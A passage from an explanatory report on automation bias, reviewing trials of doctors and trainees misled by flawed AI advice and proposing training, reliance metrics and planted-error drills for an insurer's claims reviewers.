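The most direct evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by a team led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences. It reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations, and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

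According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the doctors had to name three possible diagnoses for each case, give the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one, and propose up to three next steps. Three other doctors scored these answers without knowing which group they came from.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

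These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The effect on those who read the flawed advice may therefore have been even larger.

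The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. It does not show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. No group worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

An earlier trial by the same team has a similar gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results from the 58 trained doctors who completed the trial. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The researchers conclude in the abstract that there is a critical need for AI education. But all the doctors had this education and the researchers varied their access to the model, so the trial showed that the model helped trained doctors. On its own, the model outscored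 the doctors who used it by 11.5 points.

To find out whether training works, researchers would need untrained people as well, and would have to give sound advice to some people in each group and flawed advice to the rest. The benefit of training is then

(U_sound − U_flawed) − (T_sound − T_flawed)

where U and T are the average scores of untrained and trained people with each kind of advice. Suppose flawed advice cost untrained doctors 20 points and trained doctors 14. Training would then have prevented a loss of six points. Estimating a difference between two differences takes about four times as many people as estimating one difference with the same precision, so a trial as precise as the one in Pakistan would need roughly 180 doctors. That is a lot for one hospital, but not for a large employer that already sends hundreds of staff on a course.

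### A warning beside the advice

The team's next trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a change to what doctors saw. It gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time the doctors needed at least ten hours of structured training, according to the listing for volunteers on Decentrialz.

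Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. These doctors saw the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

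The warning was based on the average of ratings from three other AI models of different families. A doctor who took a second look at a case with a bad rating may have reasoned well from there, but had not found the problem unaided. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In ordinary use, models that learned from similar data may all make the same mistake. The light would then be green, and the doctor might check less carefully than with no light at all.

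Still, this result is more promising than anything yet known about general courses, and an insurer could use it without relying on the reviewer to stay alert. When several models disagreed about a claim, the software could withhold its recommendation and send the file to somebody with more time. The insurer would first have to check, on closed claims, how often the models disagreed when the main system was wrong and how often they disagreed when it was right.

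### Practice on a system's own mistakes

A general course teaches the reviewer that AI systems make mistakes. She would learn something more useful from ten real claims that this system got wrong, particularly if the mistakes had something in common. For example, if the insurer's tests had shown that the software does badly on very old houses, she could practise finding the documents that contradict its advice.

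In an experiment by Vicente et al. (2025), participants classified simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had advice from a simulated AI that was accurate except on one type of sample, which it consistently got wrong. They made more errors on that type than a control group that had worked without advice, and they continued to do so after the researchers took the AI away, so they seem to have learned its mistake. A reviewer who starts work with a flawed system could learn its errors in the same way, and comparing her decisions with its recommendations would not reveal them, because the two would agree.

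This is a reason to teach people about specific errors early, though Vicente et al. did not test such teaching. Some educators have begun to add practice to lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked in a web application with an AI chatbot. But general practice with a chatbot differs from practice on the known failures of the tool a person will use at work. The case for that kind of practice rests mainly on common sense, and an employer that adopts it should measure the result.

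Training cannot help a reviewer catch mistakes that nothing in the file reveals. The insurer should stop using the system for those claims, or get the missing evidence, rather than train the reviewer to be suspicious.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have the operator record a decision before the software shows its recommendation, then choose whether to keep or change that decision. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think about a case when they might otherwise accept the first plausible answer. Htin proposes a version in which judges give reasons for a sentence before they see a risk score.

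*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the pupil as disengaged and recommended calling on pupils at random. The experts thought silence alone was not enough evidence of disengagement.

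Yan randomly assigned trainees to judge each scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. The AI gave good advice in six scenarios and misleading advice in six. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first were also less likely to copy the misleading answer in full (25.8% compared with 46.8%). In these scenarios, they did about as well as trainees without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

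When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging first may still lower accuracy in these cases, because someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it even when the advice is better. Yan notes that the study was not designed to show that the two procedures were equivalent, and its confidence interval allows for a drop from about 66% to about 54%. Yan had not publicly registered the analysis plan in advance, and the participants were students at one university who chose from fixed options. However, the main result still held when Yan included the participants originally excluded for rushing or failing an attention check.

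Half of the advice in this experiment was misleading, so protection against it was very valuable. Suppose the same percentages applied to the insurer, whose system is wrong about 30 claims in 1,000. Judging first would lead to about five more correct decisions on those 30 claims. On the other 970, a one-point loss of accuracy would mean about ten more mistakes. The insurer would therefore make about five fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims if the true loss is zero, but about five more if it is one point. So with an accurate system, even a method that clearly protects people from wrong advice may not be worthwhile, unless the mistakes it prevents are worse than the ones it causes. This suggests that the insurer should use judging first only for possible refusals.

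The trial by Everett and colleagues is another reason for caution. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own did not score significantly higher overall, but they scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. This doesn't contradict Yan, because the AI in Everett's trial was usually right and nobody had planted errors in its analysis, so it was more likely to help doctors than to mislead them. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

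Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice also takes time. The doctors in Everett's study spent more than ten minutes on each case, whether their own judgment or the AI's advice came first. If an insurer adds this step without reducing the caseload, a reviewer with seven minutes for a file could type a guess just to complete the step, then accept the recommendation as before.

### Explanations as a substitute for training

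Suppliers sometimes suggest, with some merit, that staff need less training if the system explains its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that an explanation can help a doctor understand and verify the reasons for a suggested diagnosis, and that language models can give one in ordinary prose.

But a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check. This suggests that an explanation is useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. "Refused because the damage was gradual: see the plumber's report, page 2" does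 this, while "The pattern of damage is consistent with long-term seepage" sounds just as good but gives her nothing to look up. Even a useful explanation points her to evidence the software has found, so she still has to know what it tends to overlook.

### Whether people lose the skill to work alone

Training given before the system arrives may wear off, and so may skills that staff had long before. Bengio and colleagues cite a 6% fall in tumour detection from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Once introduced, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648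 done without it in the three months after.

Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it. That is a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

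The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Doctors also found adenomas in fewer patients on days when the tool was on (25.3%) than before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. If detection fell whether or not the tool was on, the workload or a change in the patients may partly explain the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for every factor.

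A Norwegian study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the difference between their first and last periods was close to zero.

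Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the tool had been permanently removed, whereas the doctors in the Polish study were switching between days with it and days without. Any loss may therefore be temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, and reflect reduced attention more than lost ability. The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it, but the doctors may have improved over the study's three years.

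The risk is therefore real enough to plan for, but nobody knows how large it is. An insurer's staff would resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones, because they would use the system every day and work without it only occasionally, such as during an outage or on an appeal.

### What airlines do about it

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. Regulators responded by making pilots practise without the automation.

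The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to give their pilots this practice in a full flight simulator at set intervals. Under section 121.423 of its regulations, pilots must manually fly at slow speed, fly an instrument departure and arrival, and keep control when the airspeed readings become unreliable. In a non-binding 2013 safety alert, the agency also encouraged airlines to promote manual flying on ordinary flights when appropriate, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors.

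Two features of these rules would transfer well to an office: pilots practise the particular situations in which the automation fails or hands back control, and the airline has to provide the time. But a reviewer who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, whereas a pilot who mishandles a simulated stall knows within seconds. Working without the software would keep the reviewer in the habit of reading files herself, but it would not improve her judgement unless somebody told her afterwards which decisions were wrong.

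### What an employer can claim, and what it should provide

After a course like the one in Pakistan, an employer can truthfully say that its staff attended and, if they passed an exam, that they knew the material on the day of the exam. It has no basis for saying that they will catch wrong advice, or for telling claimants that trained reviewers protect them from the system's mistakes. The hours might have been better spent reviewing claims. At £30 an hour, a 20-hour course costs the insurer £600 of each reviewer's time, which would also pay for an extra 13 minutes on 92 of the claims that the system recommends refusing.

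The insurer could test cheaply whether its course works. It probably can't train everyone in the same week, so it could choose at random which reviewers take the course in March and which in June. Between the two sessions, both groups would decide the same practice claims, some with correct recommendations and some with wrong ones. The June group would be the untrained comparison group that the Pakistani trials lacked. With fifty reviewers the result would be imprecise, but several insurers could pool their results.

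A defensible training programme would start from the insurer's own tests of the system. Reviewers would learn how often the software is wrong, on which kinds of claim, and which documents usually reveal the mistake. They would then practise on closed claims, at their normal pace and on their normal screen, and see the right answer after each one. The practice claims should include problems that the software failed to flag, such as an invoice that appears in two claims, because people who practise only on bad recommendations may learn to check nothing else. Exercises with planted errors can also measure how much reviewers rely on the software, but this raises questions about fairness to staff.

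Reviewers also need regular work without the software. The insurer could hide the recommendation on, say, three of the sixty files each day and have an experienced colleague check a sample of the reviewer's decisions on them. This would slow her a little. Those claimants would also lose any benefit from the system, so the insurer should choose files on which the system has not proved better than its staff. The exercise would keep the reviewer in practice and give the insurer decisions that the software had not influenced, which it needs for testing the system anyway.

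This training goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. Suppose an update fixes the software's errors on old houses but makes it worse at reading handwritten invoices. A reviewer who trained on the old version would keep overriding recommendations on old houses that are now correct, and would keep trusting the software on invoices. After testing the new version, the insurer should therefore tell reviewers what has changed and give them new practice claims before expecting them to catch the new mistakes.

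## How an organisation can measure reliance, and what it may do with the results

An insurer that trains its reviewers on the software's mistakes still has to find out whether they catch those mistakes at work. The easiest figure to produce is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer accepts, because the software already records every click. But neither a very high rate nor a lower one is enough to establish whether a reviewer thinks for herself or approves everything without reading.

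Suppose the system is wrong about 30 of 1,000 claims, and two reviewers each override 30 recommendations. One overrides the 30 wrong ones and makes no mistakes. The other overrides 30 correct ones and accepts all the wrong ones, so she decides 60 claims wrongly. Both have an agreement rate of 97%. If the system were wrong about only two claims in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.8% of the time, and she could satisfy a manager who wanted more overrides only by rejecting correct recommendations.

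The agreement rate also includes claims that the reviewer would have decided the same way without the software. Some researchers therefore count how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that this count does not show whether the reliance was appropriate either, because a person can switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

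Schemmer and colleagues proposed a more useful method in 2023, which uses only cases in which either the operator's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of her wrong first answers that she corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right first answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes her mind scores the reverse.

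Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in all. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, an AI assistant that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The published totals give four groups of decisions:

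| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians corrected 110 of the 171 errors that CORA's advice could have helped them correct, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. When CORA was wrong, they kept 31 of their 48 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they failed more than a third of the time in both situations.

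Accuracy nevertheless rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 errors, but abandoned 17 right answers after wrong advice and another six even though CORA agreed with them. Accuracy is a poor measure of self-reliance here, because the physician was right at first and the advice wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions. If the physicians had abandoned all 48 right answers, accuracy would still have risen to 78.4%.

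Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. When CORA was right, physicians corrected their own errors in 93 of 121 cases where a passage seemed to support its answer, and in 17 of 50 where none did.

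These groups are small, and the 95% interval for the 8 of 23 is 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had begun to doubt themselves may have rated the passages more generously. Still, the difference is far too large to attribute to chance, and it complicates the advice to give reviewers explanations they can check. A recommendation that cites page 2 of the plumber's report helps a reviewer who opens the report and checks whether the page proves the point. If the page is about the right leak but doesn't prove the point, she may drop a correct decision because of the citation.

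Other experiments have found that a change can improve one kind of reliance without improving the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on examples accepted more right advice than people who saw explanations that listed features, but resisted wrong advice less than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. An insurer should therefore report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately.

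An organisation should also say exactly what it counts as over-reliance, because two employers could publish different figures for identical behaviour. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older definition, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong from the start. By this definition, the physicians over-relied in 61 of 92 cases, or 66%. If only the right answers they gave up are counted, the figure is 17 of 48, or 35%.

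Neither relative measure counts the 44 cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong from the start. Both measures could therefore miss a decline in which staff gradually start making the system's mistakes themselves, as the participants in Vicente's experiment seem to have done. When a reviewer's first answer repeats the software's error, the case is left out, so her relative self-reliance could stay high while her decisions get worse. The insurer should also track how often reviewers' first answers are right.

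### Measuring without a first answer or a known right answer

Both measures require the answer the operator gave before she saw the advice and a correct answer to compare it with, but a claims office normally has neither.

The insurer could ask staff to record a first answer on a sample of files before they see the AI's advice, but doing so can change how much they rely on it. In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers who judged a scenario first were less likely to follow misleading advice. The sample might therefore make staff seem less likely to follow misleading advice than they are in everyday work. The same problem may affect much of the research, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded a first answer. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, who may behave differently from experienced staff.

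Comparing groups avoids this problem. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked court cases with and without AI recommendations. It counted over-reliance when assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers had got right. This affected few cases on each point, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses. The insurer could make the same comparison by hiding the recommendation on randomly chosen files. That would show how the software changes the group's decisions, but not whether a particular reviewer would have been right without it.

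The insurer could establish the right answers by having experienced colleagues decide a sample of files afresh, as in its tests of the software. If two experienced people disagree about a file, the insurer should not count either answer as a mistake by the reviewer. This work is expensive because wrong recommendations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 30, and if the reviewers had caught 24 of them, the estimated catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

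The insurer can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely or harmful, such as refusals on very old houses, and then correcting for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate. If the system uses a language model, Vardi and Sedoc's stability tests could help the insurer choose which files to sample, because a recommendation that fails even the simplest test is worth checking again, whatever the reviewer decided.

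Sometimes the right answer becomes clear after the decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging reliance by the outcomes people reach, which may take days or weeks to appear. The insurer could look at appeals and later repair bills. But many people whose claims it wrongly refuses never complain, and those whose claims it wrongly pays have no reason to. So it would have to contact a random sample of refused claimants and reopen a sample of paid claims.

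Records of how staff work are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people open the sources an AI cites and how much they change its drafts. A reviewer who accepts a refusal after 20 seconds without opening the plumber's report has not checked the report. But ten minutes on a file may include a phone call about something else, and a reviewer may leave a letter unchanged because it was already good. These records are most useful for spotting general problems, such as a sharp fall in the time spent on each refusal at the end of the month.

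### How a reliance drill works

Because real errors are rare, an organisation can also plant some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the reliance drill, which puts deliberate errors into AI advice to see whether the operator catches them. The paper compares this to phishing tests, in which companies send staff fake scam emails.

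The organisation first chooses an error to plant in the system's advice. The error should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would see it, and the operator must be able to reach a better answer without the advice. Otherwise, accepting the advice shows that the case was hard rather than that she relies too much on the system. An insurer, for example, can check this by giving the same file, without a recommendation, to some of her colleagues. Hunter and colleagues show that a language model will produce such errors when told to give a false answer with a convincing explanation. But the insurer may do better to reuse mistakes its software made on closed claims, since invented ones may look different.

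Next, the organisation assesses the risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives the most realistic result, but a separate test environment is safer. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a hospital could schedule drills away from emergencies or let doctors suspend a drill. They would never allow a drill on a live nuclear command and control system.

The organisation then runs the drill. In Hunter and colleagues' example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small medical error. If the doctor tries to send a draft with an error, the software blocks the email and flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant on the AI.

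Afterwards, someone checks that the false advice has done no harm and tells the staff what happened. The organisation also has to watch for less direct effects. People may become anxious about being tricked, reject sound advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

The last step is to correct the problem. Hunter and colleagues would first tell the person about the missed error, and use a training course only if the pattern continued. If many people failed, they would look for a fault in the way the organisation works. They might add safeguards or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

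A fake scam email in a phishing test affects nobody outside the company, but an error planted in a live claim affects a claimant who is waiting for money and never agreed to take part. The block on sending might fail, and even if it works, the claimant waits longer. The insurer could avoid this by placing disguised copies of closed claims in the ordinary queue. The reviewer would still lose time on a file that helps no customer, so the insurer should count it towards her sixty.

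Hunter and colleagues had not tested the drills when they proposed them. They outlined a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance, and whether they make people so suspicious that they do worse overall. No field trial of drills on AI advice appears to have followed. The recommendation that drills become standard practice therefore goes further than the evidence supports, and an insurer that adopts them should treat its first year as an experiment.

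### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used a similar method, called threat image projection, for decades. Software inserts images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray pictures of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the added image.

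In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to measure one person's performance reliably. Reliability here is the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. This is enough for a first indication, but the testing literature recommends at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for the person.

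A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, predicts how reliability rises when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of the original test. With r = 0.7 at 100 tests, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 tests and 0.9 takes about 390. If the insurer ran one drill per reviewer per working day, it would reach 0.7 after about five months and 0.9 after about 21. By then the supplier may well have changed the model. Claims reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so the insurer would have to work out its own numbers.

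The difficulty of the tests also matters. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that seven months of data on 333 cabin-baggage screeners were too unreliable to judge individuals. The correlation between screeners' results on even and odd days was only 0.33, probably in part because nearly everyone found nearly all the threats. The data were much more reliable for 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw harder pictures in which each threat always appeared in the same place in the same bag. Their correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. This suggests that the insurer should give all its reviewers the same planted files and leave out errors that nobody misses.

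Planted tests can measure a skill that people use on real cases. In Buser and colleagues' study, airport screeners' scores on planted tests predicted how they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Frequent fakes may also keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. However, screeners search the picture themselves, without a recommendation that could mislead them. The results therefore support planting errors as a way to measure performance, but don't show whether drills make people less reliant on AI.

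### Why one failed drill proves little

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors. The probability that she misses at least one in five drills is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A good reviewer will therefore fail at least once in two out of three such series. An employer that treats a single failure as proof of over-reliance will mostly identify people who had ordinary luck.

Ranking staff is no better. If all fifty of the insurer's reviewers catch exactly 80% of errors, about sixteen will still catch five out of five, while about three will miss three or more. A manager who saw these results might reward the sixteen and warn the three, although all fifty are equally good.

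The same results are much more informative about the group. Fifty reviewers doing five drills each produce 250 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. The planted errors must be reasonably varied, because if everyone sees the same five, the insurer learns only how well its staff catch those five.

The insurer also cannot rely on adjusters' skill at claims work instead of measuring how each of them uses the software. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that the teams best at answering questions were not the best at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, some weak ones accepted bad advice, and teams of middling skill balanced these two risks best. If claims work is similar, the most experienced adjuster may need as much help accepting the software's good advice as a newcomer needs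 rejecting its bad advice.

### Measuring the approval of an agent's actions

When an AI agent handles a claim in ten steps, the reviewer has no single recommendation to accept or reject. For most steps she hasn't formed her own answer before seeing the agent's, and her instructions may have shaped what the agent did. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures of reliance fail in such work because they assume a clear line between the person's contribution and the AI's.

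Approval rates are even more misleading when an agent works in several steps than they are for single recommendations. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only about 74% of its runs contain no mistake. A reviewer could approve 97% of the steps, which sounds reasonable, and still let through every faulty run if the steps she rejected were all sound.

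*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses a simpler measure. People reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Accepting a faulty plan or draft counted as over-reliance, and correcting a sound one counted as under-reliance. The insurer could count how many faulty runs a reviewer stops before the agent does something it cannot undo, and how many sound runs she interrupts.

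The insurer should also record when the reviewer stops a faulty run. If the agent misreads the slow-leak exclusion at the start of a run, she might notice when it summarises the policy, when it drafts the refusal letter, or not at all. If reviewers usually notice such errors only in the draft letter, the insurer could ask them to approve the policy summary and drop some later prompts where they catch nothing. It could also compare responses to the first and last prompts of the day to check for approval fatigue.

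Some drills should make the agent's log differ from what the agent did. For example, the log could record that the agent attached the plumber's report when the file contains only the invoice. A reviewer who reads only the log would miss this, like the participant who ordered a pizza in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Since an agent can send money and letters, the insurer should run these drills on a copy of the system that is not connected to its bank or to claimants.

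### Monitoring the people who monitor the system

An organisation that seriously tries to measure reliance will also record which documents its employees open, how long they take and how often they are wrong. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use audit logs as an example of how improving accountability can create privacy risks. A claimant benefits if the insurer can find out that nobody opened the plumber's report, but the reviewer may reasonably object if her manager can see how long she paused over every file.

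In the EU, data protection law requires an employer to tell staff what personal data it collects and why, and to collect no more than it needs for that purpose. An insurer often does not need to store reviewers' names with the results to find out whether they catch wrong refusals as a group. If it uses an AI system to evaluate their performance, that system may be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, even though the claims software is not. Reviewers would then have some protection as workers assessed by AI that they do not have as users of the claims software.

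The insurer should tell reviewers before the first drill that it will plant errors, roughly how often, who will see the results and when it will delete them. It doesn't need to tell them which files are drills. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the airport was monitoring them, and the data were still useful. Secret drills might produce more realistic results once, but staff who found out would have good reason to distrust every later instruction about the system.

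Each reviewer should get her own results immediately, because feedback is the part of a drill most likely to help her. Managers should normally see only team results. If the insurer wants to look at individual scores, it should wait until it has run enough drills to make them reliable, and first check whether the person has an unusually heavy queue or unusually hard files. Missing a planted error is a weak reason for discipline, because it harms no claimant.

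Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. An insurer that did this could encourage reviewers to override recommendations just to raise their scores. The reviewer in the earlier example catches half of the system's 30 errors in 1,000 claims and overrides 2% of its correct recommendations, so she makes about 34 mistakes. Suppose she starts overriding anything that looks slightly odd, and now catches 24 of the 30 errors but overrides 10% of the correct recommendations. Her catch rate rises from 50% to 80%, which earns her a larger bonus, but she now makes about 103 mistakes, so three times as many customers get the wrong decision.

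The airport data suggest this risk is realistic. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted threat, while others did so for up to 19% of bags. People who raise more alarms find more threats even if they are no better at telling threats from harmless objects. The insurer should therefore include correct recommendations among its test files and count how often reviewers reject them. It should not set a target for overrides, because a reviewer can meet one by changing a few small payments by £20.

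### When to change the work or withdraw the system

The pattern of failures often shows what the organisation should change. If reviewers catch most planted errors in the morning but far fewer late in the day, or fewer whenever the queue is long, the insurer should reduce the caseload or give reviewers more frequent breaks. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU already has a similar rule for airport screeners, who may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to prevent their performance from declining. Researchers know little about whether 20 minutes is the right limit, but the rule makes the employer responsible for preventing fatigue.

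If almost everyone misses the same kind of error, training individuals will not help. The insurer should find out whether anything in the file would have revealed the mistake. If so, the software could show the reviewer that document. If not, the insurer should withdraw the recommendations for those claims. If reviewers, like the physicians who used CORA, usually resist wrong advice unless a cited document seems to support it, the insurer should change how the software presents citations. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that indicate whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject.

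The insurer should withdraw the recommendations for any group of claims on which reviewers do worse with the software than without it. It has to make this comparison separately for refusals, because many correct small payments could otherwise outweigh a smaller number of wrongful refusals.

A system can also become unacceptable while reviewers perform as well as ever. The number of wrong recommendations that get past them is

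N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the system's error rate and c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. For 1,000 recommended refusals, with an error rate of 3% and a catch rate of 80%, six wrongful refusals get through. Suppose the insurer has decided to suspend the system if the number exceeds ten. If the reviewers' catch rate falls to 60%, twelve get through and the insurer has to act. But twelve also get through if an update doubles the error rate to 6% and the reviewers still catch 80%. An insurer that watched only its staff would miss this.

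The AI Act requires organisations to monitor high-risk systems but sets no such limit, and no research could supply one for every kind of decision. The insurer has to choose the limit itself, and should do so before it sees the results, because a manager whose targets depend on the software will be tempted to raise the limit once the system has crossed it. The insurer also needs enough trained staff to decide refusals without the software for a few weeks. If it has cut too many of them, it cannot suspend the system when the limit is crossed.

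## When it is fair to blame a worker for following the system

An insurer can learn from tests and drills how often its reviewers as a group miss a wrong recommendation, but it still has to decide what to do after a particular mistake. Say a homeowner proves that the insurer should have paid for her burst pipe, and a manager finds that the claims reviewer accepted the software's recommendation to refuse after less than four minutes. The insurer owes the homeowner the money whoever was at fault. Whether it may reprimand the reviewer, cut her bonus or dismiss her depends on what the reviewer could have done differently.

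### The moral crumple zone

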